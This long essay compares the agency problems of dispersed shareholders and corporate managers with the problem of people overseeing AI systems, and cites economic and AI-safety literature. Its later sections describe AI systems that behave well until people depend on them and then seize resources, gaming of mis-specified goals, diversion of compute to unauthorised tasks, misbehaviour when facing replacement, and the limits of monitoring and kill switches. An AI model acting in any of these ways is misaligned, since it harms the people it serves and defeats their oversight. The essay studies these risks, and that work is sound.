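Ordinary shareholders in some of the largest American companies could not remove the person in charge even if they all voted together. Meta and Alphabet have special classes of shares that let their founders keep control. Snap went public in 2017 by selling shares with no votes. By the finance professor Jay Ritter's count, roughly three in ten companies that went public in the United States in 2021 had shares with unequal votes.

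Suppose a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one. If she owns a fraction *f* of all the shares, she has a majority when

10*f* > 1 − *f*,

which means she needs only slightly more than 9 percent of the company. Nobody can outbid her or defeat her in a proxy contest. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1988 that each share should carry one vote for this kind of reason. When votes and profits go together, anyone who wants control has to pay for a large part of the company's profits as well, which discourages people who want control only for what they can take.

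Founders have much more to lose from waste than the salaried managers Berle and Means described, because nine percent of a very large company can be worth many billions. Investors also know about the unequal votes when they buy, so they can pay less for the shares. But they can't predict how the founder will behave 20 years later. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that companies with unequal votes typically start out with a higher valuation than similar companies, but lose this advantage within about a decade.

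Many other companies have left the stock market or never joined it. Craig Doidge, Andrew Karolyi and René Stulz counted about 8,000 listed American companies in 1996 and about 4,100 in 2012. Most of the companies that disappeared did so through mergers, and fewer small companies listed their shares. Some now belong to private equity firms, which supervise managers closely. This corrects the managers, but it removes scattered shareholders instead of protecting them.

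### Countries where ownership stayed concentrated

In *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (1998), La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer looked for the ultimate owners of the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 rich economies, using data mostly from 1995 and 1996. They traced votes through chains of companies and called a company "widely held" if nobody controlled at least 20 percent of its votes.

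| Countries | Widely held | Controlled by a family | Controlled by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| 12 with stronger shareholder protection | 48% | 25% | 14% |
| 15 with weaker shareholder protection | 27% | 34% | 22% |

All 20 of the British companies and 16 of the 20 American ones were widely held. In Argentina, Greece, Austria and several other countries, almost no companies were widely held. The pattern was stronger among medium-sized companies. Where protection was good, 38 percent of them were widely held, compared with 13 percent where it was poor.

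La Porta and his colleagues explain this by the risk of giving up control in a country with weak laws. An owner who sells control may be robbed by the next controller, as he could have robbed others, so he keeps enough votes to prevent it. Small investors expect theft and pay little for shares, which makes selling even less attractive. The Belgian billionaire Albert Frère reportedly called minority shareholders fools, and bigger fools the more they held.

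Large companies in such countries had few scattered shareholders to protect from managers. The usual conflict was between small investors and a controlling family or government. This complicates the American precedent. If share ownership spreads widely only where that is fairly safe, the countries with many widely held companies are the ones where managers were easiest to restrain, and their experience will make delegation look safer than it would have been elsewhere.

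The link between law and ownership is less certain than the table suggests. If the law made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 48 and 27 percent would still arise by chance about one time in sixteen. Aminadav and Papaioannou (2016), in *Corporate Control around the World*, used a much larger sample of more than 40,000 companies in 127 countries. They measured how often a shareholder's votes would turn a losing coalition into a winning one. If three shareholders hold 49, 49 and 2 percent, any two can win, so all three have equal power. This method largely avoids the dispute in the American studies over whether to use a cut-off of 5, 10 or 20 percent.

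Aminadav and Papaioannou found that companies were more often widely held where the law made it easier to sue insiders for self-dealing. Ownership was more concentrated where governments regulated employment and new businesses more heavily. Marco Pagano and Paolo Volpin theorize that controlling owners and workers form a political alliance, which gets workers job protection and owners weak rules on investors' rights. If so, politics shaped both the law and ownership. Clifford Holderness studied 8,076 companies in 32 countries and found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between legal protection for investors and how concentrated ownership was.

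Britain is the clearest exception. Cheffins (2001), in *Does Law Matter?*, argues from its history that widely held companies don't require a highly specific set of company and securities laws. British law gave shareholders little protection when ownership separated from control, and *Dividends as a Substitute for Corporate Law* suggests that dividends partly made up for this. A company that has to pay out cash every year leaves insiders less to take, and a missed payment warns investors of trouble. So the law is probably not the only way to make dispersed ownership safe enough.

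### How long did correction take?

The delay between complaint and remedy could be a few years or more than sixty. William Ripley attacked insiders' dealings in *Main Street and Wall Street* (1927), a few years before Congress acted. The economist Alfred Marshall mentioned managers' taste for excessive growth in *Industry and Trade* (1919), but hostile bidders did not attack it on a large scale until the 1980s. Until 1992, a shareholder who wanted to discuss a vote with more than ten others first had to file a detailed document with the SEC.

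| Complaint | Early diagnosis | Major correction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders profit secretly from their positions | Ripley, 1927 | Federal securities laws, 1933–34 | 6–7 years |
| Companies grow too large for shareholders' good | Marshall, 1919 | Hostile takeovers, 1980s | Over 60 years |
| Shareholders can't organise | Berle and Means, 1932 | SEC lets them communicate freely, 1992 | 60 years |
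| Managers own too few shares | Berle and Means, 1932 | Shares and options make up almost half of chief executives' pay, 1994 | 62 years |
| Managers choose their own supervisors | Berle and Means, 1932 | New York Stock Exchange requires mostly independent boards, 2003 | 71 years |
| Executives falsify accounts, as at Enron | Enron's collapse, 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Under a year |

The delays could reasonably be measured from other dates. Starting from Adam Smith would add about 150 years to most of them, and some of the corrections were incomplete. But Congress clearly acted fastest after a crash or scandal had cost investors a great deal. Problems that lowered profits a little each year lasted for decades. Britain was slow too. In *Corporate Ownership and Control*, Cheffins traces a modern separation of ownership and control to the railways of the mid-nineteenth century, but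 finds that the present British system was not established until after 1950.

Shareholders could survive such long delays because little of what they lost was permanent. They still received dividends, could sell their shares, and kept their votes even when they had no practical use for them. Those votes were still valid when bidders and institutions eventually found a use for them.

### What made correction possible?

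Four conditions were present in the United States for most of the period.

1. Courts worked. Judges could order powerful insiders to repay money, and insiders generally obeyed.
2. People could buy and sell votes along with shares. In politics each small voter's influence stays small, but a bidder could gather thousands of shareholders' votes into a majority within weeks.
3. Rival bidders existed, with money to buy companies and other managers ready to run them. Pension funds helped by selling their shares to bidders and investing in buyout funds.
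4. The state was outside managers' control. Managers won over many state legislatures, but they could not stop Congress from passing the securities laws or get it to ban hostile bids.

Shareholders also need protection from the state. In the model from *The Limits of Financial Globalization*, all investors risk having the state take their wealth, and outside investors also risk losing it to company insiders. A government strong enough to restrain managers may be strong enough to take investors' wealth itself, so shareholders need some limits on its power.

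It isn't clear that all four conditions were necessary. Britain managed for a long time without strong shareholder law. Hostile takeovers were rare in Japan, yet 18 of the 20 largest companies that La Porta and his colleagues studied there had no owner with 20 percent of the votes. But many of those companies belonged to business groups whose members held shares in one another, and half of the 20 had an owner or group with at least 10 percent of the votes.

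### How far can one country's history take the argument?

For a century, scattered American shareholders kept most of the benefits of ownership while salaried managers made nearly all the decisions. Owners like these can lose day-to-day control without eventually losing everything.

A single success cannot show how likely success was. The United States had an unusually large stock market and grew rich for many reasons, and we cannot observe how it would have done without its securities laws or takeovers. The remedies also overlapped, so economists cannot easily say which of them changed managers' behaviour. By the mid-1990s managers held more stock options, boards had more independent directors, institutional shareholders were larger, and managers remembered the takeovers of the 1980s.

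Other countries add only limited independent evidence, because many took their company law from Britain or France, often as colonies, along with courts and political institutions that affect investors in other ways. The best evidence comes from single rules that took effect on a known date, such as the two-day deadline for reporting option grants. But each of these rules addressed only one abuse, and the whole effort to correct managers' drift had no single start date.

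## Are people who rely on AI in the position of shareholders?

Paul Christiano, whose worry Robin Hanson disputed, described in a 2019 essay how people might lose control to AI without any dramatic seizure of power. Machine learning tries many strategies and keeps the ones that score well, so it improves fastest at goals that can be measured quickly. It is much easier, for example, to measure whether a campaign has persuaded Bob to vote for Alice than whether Alice would help build the society Bob wants. Christiano feared that AI would pursue measurable goals ever more powerfully, at the expense of what people care about. Companies would increase their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. The essay mentions investors only briefly, suggesting that they might try to do some good with those profits, but their advisers would merely convince them that it was working.

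In the second half of the essay, some AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake, because that helps them pass whatever test people set. They behave well until so much depends on them that people could not recover if many of them failed at once, at which point an automated company might take the money.

Christiano's investors resemble the scattered shareholders of 1929, who could hardly check what managers told them. Hanson used this resemblance to argue against Christiano in his reply, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. If this is an agency problem, he argued, economists have studied it for decades. Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers on principals and agents, and he thought that anyone who considers AI a special case has to show why.

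Many people who work on AI accept that the two problems are related. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats the alignment problem, the task of getting AI to pursue what people intend, as a principal-agent problem of the kind economists study. An article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) describes alignment as a new agency dilemma, even though AI has no self-interest in the traditional sense and causes trouble by following its instructions too literally. Agency theory requires only that the agent pursue something different from what the principal wants, as a system does when it relentlessly maximises a badly chosen measure.

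### Where an agency rent comes from

A standard textbook model shows why clever agents don't have to be expensive. An owner hires a manager for a project that succeeds 80 percent of the time if he works hard and 40 percent of the time if he doesn't. For him, working hard is as bad as losing $10,000. The owner sees only whether the project succeeded. She can pay him a bonus for success but can't fine him for failure.

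A bonus of *w* makes hard work worthwhile only if

0.8*w* − $10,000 ≥ 0.4*w*,

so she has to offer $25,000. On average he receives $20,000 for $10,000 worth of effort, and the other $10,000 is his agency rent. In general, if the chance of success is *p*₁ with hard work and *p*₀ without it, and hard work costs *c*, the rent is

*p*₀*c*/(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

The rent is zero if the project never succeeds unless the manager works hard, because success then proves that he did. It also disappears if managers compete for the job and the winner pays the owner $10,000 for it. The manager's intelligence doesn't appear in the formula because he already makes the best possible choice. Hanson was referring to this when he observed that economists model agents as infinitely smart and still find limited rents.

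But the manager has only two choices, and the owner knows both. Suppose a cleverer manager finds that for $1,000 he can fake a success that fools her 90 percent of the time. Faking brings him $21,500 on average, while honest work brings him $10,000. The owner now pays an average of $22,500 for nothing. The manager's intelligence matters a great deal here because it gives him an option the owner hadn't thought of when she set the bonus.

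### What the models leave out

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson made this objection to Hanson in 2020, after searching the agency literature and consulting economists who work on contracts. They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. In nearly all the others, the principal knows everything the agent could do. These models rule out nasty surprises by assumption, so we can't use them to predict whether AI will produce one. Carlier and Davidson also warned that results in this field depend heavily on details, so a modest rent in one model is weak evidence about the rent in a different situation.

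Hanson answered that real principals are already ignorant of much that their agents could do. If models without this ignorance had failed to explain much of real agency problems, he argued, economists would have had good reason to add it. He concluded that either people's ignorance about AI differs greatly in kind or scale, or a model that included it would be a useful contribution, which those who worry about AI should build. Carlier and Davidson had heard from economists that such models teach little because their conclusions follow almost directly from their assumptions, but Hanson pointed out that the conclusions of supply and demand models do too.

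Corporate history gives Hanson some support. Shareholders didn't know that managers could backdate options until a finance professor noticed the pattern in share prices, and the practice cost them only a small part of what their companies earned. Enron's shareholders lost almost everything, but most other companies' shareholders did not. However, managers were only about as intelligent as shareholders, and a single professor could work out what the managers were doing.

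Experiments with AI suggest that a more capable agent can leave its principal worse off. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained systems of differing ability on goals that were slightly wrong. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the more capable systems often scored higher on the stated goal and lower on the intended one. In a traffic simulation where the stated goal was a high average speed, the more capable systems kept cars from merging onto a highway so that the cars already on it could drive fast. This doesn't show that the harm would last, because a traffic engineer would soon notice the cars waiting to merge and change the goal. People would find it much harder to notice a subtler error in work they could not follow.

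Economists have begun to build the kind of model Hanson asked for. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a company whose owners give computing capacity to an AI agent, which splits it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the intended problem. One company's loss of control can harm others, so investors may ignore part of the harm when they decide how much AI to buy. The prospect of a shared loss also makes useful work less rewarding for the agent, which encourages it to divert more capacity. Hanson's proportional scaling covers only what a principal loses to her own agent and omits this harm to others.

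### Who would enforce the contract?

In most agency models, a court enforces whatever the two sides have agreed. Stuart Armstrong argued in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that the modest rents Hanson expects agents to take depend on this enforcement. Hanson had asked whether a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse with cleverer ministers. Armstrong cited Edward V of England, who was twelve when his protector took the throne as Richard III and probably had him killed. The chief administrator of the Siamese kingdom of Ayutthaya deposed its ten-year-old king after 36 days. Armstrong argued that agents in business rarely go so far because strong institutions would punish them.

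A list of deposed child rulers doesn't show how often advisers deposed them. One reader pointed out that the rate should be compared with the rate for adult rulers. If advisers overthrew children no more often than adults, a large gap in wisdom between principal and agent would seem to matter less than Armstrong suggests. Nobody in the exchange produced those figures, but his point about institutions doesn't depend on them because it applies to rulers of any age.

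Carlier and Davidson report a reason for optimism suggested by Ben Garfinkel, another researcher. If people could not enforce their agreements with AI systems, they would soon find out and stop using the systems, so wherever people use AI we should expect enforcement to work. This is persuasive as long as people can easily stop using AI, but less so if they come to depend on it before enforcement fails, as in the second half of Christiano's essay.

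In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), the law professor Tallarita asked what AI safety and corporate governance could teach each other. He wrote just after OpenAI's board, which answered to a non-profit rather than investors, had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, a large investor with no formal say, offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, and the board reinstated him within days. Matteo Gatti's review in Jotwell (2024) reports Tallarita's view that this was close to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. A chapter of the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* attributes similar pressure to "superstakeholders", whose large stakes in a company's future profits give them influence even when its rules keep shareholders weak. OpenAI's directors had the formal power to choose the chief executive, just as shareholders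 have the formal power to choose directors, but they could not enforce their decision.

Tallarita worries most about events that nobody foresaw. No contract can cover everything, so it matters who has the right to decide what it leaves out. In a company, shareholders have that right through the directors they elect. The equivalent for an AI system would be the power to change it or switch it off. Tallarita doubts that a company could do either if the system had become uncontrollable, so he wants governments to apply the sort of extraordinary controls they use for nuclear weapons and dangerous germs.

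### Modest rents that never stop

Christiano denied that his story required unusually large rents. He told Carlier and Davidson that AI systems might earn ordinary rents and save them until they had more influence over the future than people did. People could meanwhile grow richer every year. Agency models measure how much an agent can extract, but not what the agent does with it afterwards.

Suppose people own all the capital to begin with, and the AI systems that manage it keep a tenth of the return and reinvest it. Each time the economy doubles, people's wealth grows by only 90 percent, so their share of the total falls by 5 percent. If the AI systems keep a fraction λ, people's share after *n* doublings is

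(1 − λ/2)ⁿ.

After the economy had doubled ten times, people would be 613 times richer than at the start and would own 60 percent of everything. After fifty doublings they would own 8 percent. People could therefore lose control of most of the economy even if Hanson is right that rents grow only in proportion to it.

American history doesn't rule this out, because the economy has grown only about twentyfold since 1929. That is a little over four doublings, and on these figures people would still own about 80 percent after that many. Human managers' rents also stayed with people, because managers spent part of them, paid tax on them and left the rest to their heirs, who usually became shareholders.

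The example assumes that AI systems can own property. Hanson compared AI systems to slaves, whose owners took most of what the slaves earned above subsistence. If the law gives everything an AI system earns to its human owner, the system can accumulate only what it hides.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence even if every AI system did what its user asked. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, choosing what to buy or going on strike, and partly because these institutions need people to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an institution without it.

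About 60 percent of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy's output. A coffee company needs farmers, baristas and customers who earn wages. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A dictator who orders his army to fire on a crowd depends on the soldiers to obey, and some of them may have relatives in the crowd. There is a limit even to how harmful an ideology can be, because one that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

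If AI can do all this work more cheaply, competition will push institutions to use it. A company that makes a person check every decision will lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind its rivals. As institutions stop needing people, people's deliberate influence weakens too, since a strike, for example, achieves nothing if the institution doesn't need the strikers' work.

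Kulveit and colleagues' best evidence comes from "rentier states", whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue. They need less tax from their citizens, and can often afford to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite instead of giving everyone a say. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, shows that this outcome isn't inevitable. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

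Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution could keep the others in check. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everybody an income, for instance, they argue that citizens would depend on the state just when the state no longer depended on them. Companies would also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but have less and less say in where the economy is going. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. The first could lead to the second. They say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. They would like people to explore ideas such as AI delegates, which would argue for a person's interests and keep pace with other AI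 systems.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose power this way, but doubts that everyone would. If the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies had truthful AI advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose control, and such a small group should be able to agree to stop it. The essay therefore guesses that two other dangers, AI that seeks power and a small elite that keeps power, are each about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to AI that works as intended.

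A reply published with the essay disputes that the people at the top control their institutions even now. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the name of the king, whose predecessors once decided what to collect and how to spend it. Another reader objected that kings did not lose their powers quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they remembered his execution. The monarchy is therefore better evidence that rulers can keep a title after losing its power than that power can be lost without anyone noticing.

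### What shareholders had that others may lack

Shareholders seem at first to be a counterexample to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. A large company needs almost nothing from someone who owns a thousandth of a percent of it. She does no work there, and she probably bought her shares from another investor, so the company never received her money. Yet the company still pays her a dividend. Evidently, institutions can keep serving people for a very long time without needing them.

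A shareholder who thinks a company's managers are wasting her money can sell her shares and buy shares in another company. Someone who distrusts one AI system can likewise switch to another, but switching won't help if the problem lies in how all companies and governments have come to work, because nobody can leave the whole economy.

She could also sue, and managers usually obeyed the judgment because the state could seize their property or imprison them. The state took investors' complaints seriously partly because it needed people like her. Congress passed the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 under pressure from voters who had lost savings in the crash, and whose taxes and labor the country relied on. Correcting the corporate problem required working courts and an independent state, which were made up of people and depended on them.

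Most small shareholders could also work. If managers stole their savings, they still had wages to live on, so they could wait years for the law to improve. A pensioner who loses her pension is in a much worse position, and people who could no longer earn anything would be in a similar one.

The separation of ownership and control removed owners from the management of companies, but the managers, workers, customers, judges and legislators were all still human. A shareholder lost influence over one institution while the institutions around it still depended on her. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which all of them stop depending on people at about the same time, which has no precedent in the history of the company.

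The argument is much weaker if AI replaces only part of what people do. Someone who lets an AI system handle her investments or purchases today is still a worker and a voter, and she can dismiss the system as easily as she could dismiss a fund manager. Her position is close to a shareholder's, and may even be better, because switching systems costs her less than a proxy contest would.

### Would owners keep their share?

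People might keep their influence by owning the machines, even if nobody needed their labour. Beren Millidge, cited by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that this would fail, and compares human owners to the English landed aristocracy. When the Industrial Revolution began, aristocrats owned most of the land, then the main form of capital, and dominated Parliament, but within two centuries they had become a minor force.

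Millidge thinks landowners lost their position because the most valuable kind of capital changed. Factories and railways earned far more than farmland, and the people who understood them were mostly newcomers. A factory owner who expected a site to be very profitable could rent it for little more than a farmer would pay, because the landlord didn't know how much the factory would earn. The factory owner kept the profit left after rent and used it to build another factory.

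Millidge doubts that anyone can properly buy a little of every new business, as an aristocrat could have tried to do by selling his land. Much of the growth in an economic revolution takes place in young companies that the public cannot yet invest in, and an index fund buys them only after their founders have made most of the gain. Millidge also expects AI managers to know far more than the companies' owners, so owners would lose practical control well before they lost their wealth.

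*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects human owners to do much better. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, competition should keep those wages low, because anyone who can afford the computing power can copy a good AI worker. Its pay should fall towards the cost of running it, leaving it nothing to save. Governments could also tax any wages left over. Unlike the aristocrats, owners could also have extremely capable AI systems to find new investments for them, as promising as the railways once were.

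The replies to the essay raise some doubts about this. Competition pushes down companies' profits too, but some companies still get ahead of their rivals and grow enormous, and an AI system might do the same. It could record what it buys for itself as a business expense, which would make it as hard to tax as a multinational company. In 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in the leading private AI companies. The critic's supporters point out that this restriction on buying shares would hold back AI investors at least as much as human ones.

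The aristocracy is a weaker precedent than it first appears, because aristocrats lost their position to other people, who could own property and had their own reasons to want it. AI systems would play the same role only if the law let them own property or if they could take it unnoticed. The critic sees no competitive pressure to let them own capital, because a company whose AI earns money for human owners can be just as ruthless as one whose AI earns it for itself. Shareholders' experience also supports the critic, since most of them could not have named the industries that would dominate the next fifty years, yet many did well by owning a little of everything.

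Even if the critic is right, only people who own capital would benefit. By the Federal Reserve's estimates, the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. The critic acknowledges that economic power would become highly concentrated. Someone with no savings has no dividends to live on while she waits for the managers to improve, so she is not in the position of a shareholder.

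### Giving everyone shares

A government could respond by making everybody an owner. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare ways of sharing wealth after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, by which they mean AI and robots that can do essentially all human work. They rank the proposals by how much control each gives citizens over both the capital and the income from it.

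| Scheme | What each citizen receives | Who can put pressure on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | The owners |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | The state, through taxes and laws |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends on shares the state holds | The state, also by voting the shares |
| Universal basic capital | Shares | Citizens, by voting the shares |
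| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares and a switch on some machines | Citizens, also by turning the machines off |

A basic income depends on the state remaining willing to pay it. Trammell and Ho think it may be too pessimistic to assume the payments would stop, because rich countries already support many people who don't work, especially the elderly. But those countries still depend on most of their citizens, and today's workers expect to need the same support when they are old. Shares would give people a legal claim of their own, though they would still need a court to enforce it.

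Universal basic capital would also recreate dispersed ownership in an extreme form. Suppose a country divides a company worth $5 trillion equally among its 250 million adults, giving each a $20,000 stake. If the managers waste $100 billion, each adult loses $400, so it would make no sense for any of them to spend $10,000 on stopping it. Even at the Pennsylvania Railroad in 1929, the 20 largest shareholders held 2.7 percent of the stock, while any 20 adults here would hold less than a hundred-thousandth of one percent.

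Trammell and Ho mention that the state might restrict people's right to sell, so that nobody could squander a lifetime's income. The critic in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly suggests that the state tax AI, give everyone the money to invest and let them spend only the returns. Such a rule would protect careless savers, but it would also protect managers, because a bidder could never buy a majority and an activist fund could not build up a 6 percent stake. If people could sell freely, though, some would sell early and cheaply, and ownership would become concentrated again.

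Czechoslovakia tried something close to universal basic capital in 1992. Any adult could buy a book of vouchers for about a week's wages and exchange them for shares in state companies. Most people knew little about the companies, and investment funds offered to choose for them. One promoter promised to pay back ten times what the vouchers had cost. The funds collected more than 70 percent of the vouchers in the first round, and some of their managers then stripped assets from the companies they controlled. Economists use the Czech term "tunnelling" for this kind of self-dealing. The scheme had distributed the shares before anyone was ready to protect the new owners, and the Czech Republic did not set up a securities regulator until 1998. The law was unusually weak in those years, so a country with good courts might do much better.

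A sovereign wealth fund would avoid the problem of scattered votes, and Trammell and Ho consider this one of its advantages. But citizens would then have to supervise the fund, and they could do so only by voting for the politicians who appoint its managers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that a state run by AI would have less reason to listen to voters, the fund would give that state even more power over them.

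Trammell and Ho mention kill switches mainly to show how far direct control could go, and they acknowledge the immense risks of attaching them to critical equipment. A switch would replace the threat of a strike that workers have now. One person who turned off her machine would lose her income from it and barely affect anyone else, so the owners would have to act together, as strikers do. The switch would also have to work, and Tallarita doubts that it would.

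Timing may matter as much as the choice of scheme. Shareholders waited about sixty years for some of their remedies, but could still use their votes when those remedies came. Trammell and Ho expect technology to widen the range of possible schemes at first, but think what is politically possible may later begin to shrink. Citizens who want shares or switches would do best to demand them while governments and companies still need their work.

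## Which of the correctives depend on managers being human?

Some correctives changed what managers wanted to do, by threatening them with prison or paying them in shares. Others limited what managers could do, or removed them from their jobs, regardless of what they wanted. Limits work on any agent that can't get round them, even one that has nothing to lose and so wouldn't respond to a threat.

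Kolt argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on AI agents. Lawyers and economists developed them for human beings. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) are more hopeful. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, they argue that AI agents can have hidden information and goals that conflict with their principal's, so tools designed to study human agents should apply to them too. Both views may be partly right, because a theory can describe a problem well even if its remedies depend on the agent being human.

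### Punishment and pay

A manager who falsifies the accounts can lose his savings, his freedom and his reputation. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin followed 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2006. Ninety-three percent lost their jobs, and 28 percent faced criminal charges. The prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

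AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so Kolt finds it unclear how fines or prison could deter them. In the earlier calculation for self-dealing, the penalty *P* is zero for such an agent, however likely it is to get caught. Developers might be able to make agents care about these things, but an agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

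Like an AI agent, a company cannot go to prison, but courts fine it and punish the people who acted for it. They could also make the developer of an AI agent, or the business that uses it, pay for the harm the agent does. A developer who expects to pay $50 million if its agent steals has a good reason to test the agent carefully. But the penalty affects the agent only through people who know how to change it. The threat of damages is also limited by what the developer can pay. If a developer has $1 billion and its agent does $20 billion of harm, it can pay for only a twentieth of that harm.

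Share pay depends even more directly on what the agent wants, because the formula for a manager's best share assumes that he wants money. The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, whom Kolt quotes, wrote that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". A developer could program an agent to care about its own wealth, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver objects that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve.

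A bonus offers a manager something he already wants. The rewards that developers use in training instead change the AI system itself, making it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, so owners of AI agents may lose the benefit of share pay. They may still face one of its main faults. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI and warn that improving performance on the tasks a designer can measure may worsen it on the tasks she can't.

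Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. An AI agent that misinforms a customer about a company's refund policy may not know how to handle an unfamiliar question, in which case a bonus would not help. This objection should matter less as agents become more capable.

### Debt, takeovers and boards

Much of the effect of debt did not depend on what managers wanted. A company that owes $60 million in interest every year has $60 million less to waste. An owner can similarly give an AI agent a spending limit, a list of permitted suppliers or a fixed amount of computing power. Managers also avoided waste because they would lose their jobs in a bankruptcy, and that part of the effect would disappear with an AI agent.

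Takeovers also worked partly through fear. Phillips and Unocal kept their independence, but their managers cut spending because they had nearly lost it. An AI agent may not care whether it keeps its position, and the result could be worse if it does. Rauba and colleagues cite simulations in which models from several developers misbehaved after learning that they were about to be replaced. Managers who adopted poison pills also resisted replacement, but they had to do it in public and persuade judges to allow it.

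Replacing a company's management through a takeover requires a rival who would run it better. If both companies use copies of the same AI model, and the model makes the important decisions, the target is worth no more under the bidder than before, so a takeover would achieve nothing even if bidding were free. Two different models may also make similar mistakes if their developers trained them on similar material. But switching from one AI system to another could cost so little that even a small improvement would justify it.

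Boards need to understand what managers tell them. General Motors' directors struggled to do so even with human managers. Kolt expects it to be harder with AI agents, which may work too fast and at too large a scale for people to follow, and may make business decisions that are hard to evaluate. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, whom he cites, see a contradiction in relying on people to monitor systems designed to outperform them.

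Rauba and colleagues give three reasons why a supervisor may know less than an AI agent working for it:

1. The agent may have read material that the supervisor has not, because each can take in only a limited amount of text at a time.
2. The agent's behaviour depends on an enormous number of numerical settings, which people can read out but not easily interpret.
3. The supervisor may see only an explanation that the agent wrote afterwards, and not the reasoning that led to the decision.

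Directors overseeing a chief executive have much the same trouble as people overseeing an AI. They have not read everything he has, they cannot inspect his brain, and he explains his decisions afterwards. With an AI, the gap in ability would be a new problem if it grew so large that directors could not judge a proposal even with all the documents in front of them.

Other AI agents could do some of the monitoring. Kolt calls this promising but possibly dangerous, because the monitors could fail in the same ways as the agents they watch, and people might come to trust them too much. Even when monitoring finds a problem, someone still has to act on it.

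Institutional investors' influence depended very little on managers' motives. When State Street voted against boards that had no women, it put pressure on directors, whatever the chief executive wanted. A group of large customers or insurers could similarly set one rule for thousands of AI agents, for instance by refusing to deal with any agent that doesn't keep complete records. This requires only that a person has the power to enforce the rule.

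### Careers and reputations

Shareholders also benefited from pressures that nobody designed to protect them. In *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm* (1980), the economist Eugene Fama argued that the job market disciplines managers even if they own no shares. Employers judge a manager partly by how well his present company does, and adjust what they will pay him accordingly.

Suppose a manager's neglect costs his company $500,000 this year, and employers conclude that he is worth $50,000 a year less than they had thought. If he has a very long career ahead of him, the lost wages are worth $500,000 today at an interest rate of 10 percent, so he bears the whole loss. Fama called this "settling up". He also expected managers to watch one another, since a company's poor results harm the prospects of all its managers, and a junior manager can gain by overtaking a lazy superior.

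Settling up works less well near the end of a career, because a manager three years from retirement would lose only about $124,000. Large losses are a bigger problem, because no manager earns enough in a lifetime to make up for wasting $100 million. But reputations seem to matter. Stuart Gilson reported in 1989 that managers who left companies in financial distress did not work for another exchange-listed company for at least three years.

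An AI agent has no wages or retirement to consider, but its developer can lose future sales. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, whom Kolt cites, suggest that developers may be highly sensitive to their reputations and might train their agents to take this into account. A developer's reputation could even be more informative than a manager's, because if one copy of a model cheats a customer, other customers learn something about the copies they use. As with managers, though, misconduct hurts a developer's reputation only if people notice it and can trace it.

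### Staff who refuse or report

A chief executive cannot falsify a large company's accounts alone. At the telephone company WorldCom, accountants who made false entries objected and thought about resigning, but most of them carried on. Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, and her team then traced $3.8 billion of false entries and reported them to the board's audit committee in June 2002.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how often employees expose fraud. They started with shareholders' lawsuits against American companies with more than $750 million of assets and removed cases that looked frivolous, which left 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004. They read the press coverage and legal documents to identify who first revealed each one.

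Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds that the companies' own leaders did not reveal. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13 percent each. Auditors and the SEC, whose job it was to find fraud, exposed 10 percent and 7 percent. The study doesn't cover frauds that nobody discovered, which probably outnumber the discovered ones.

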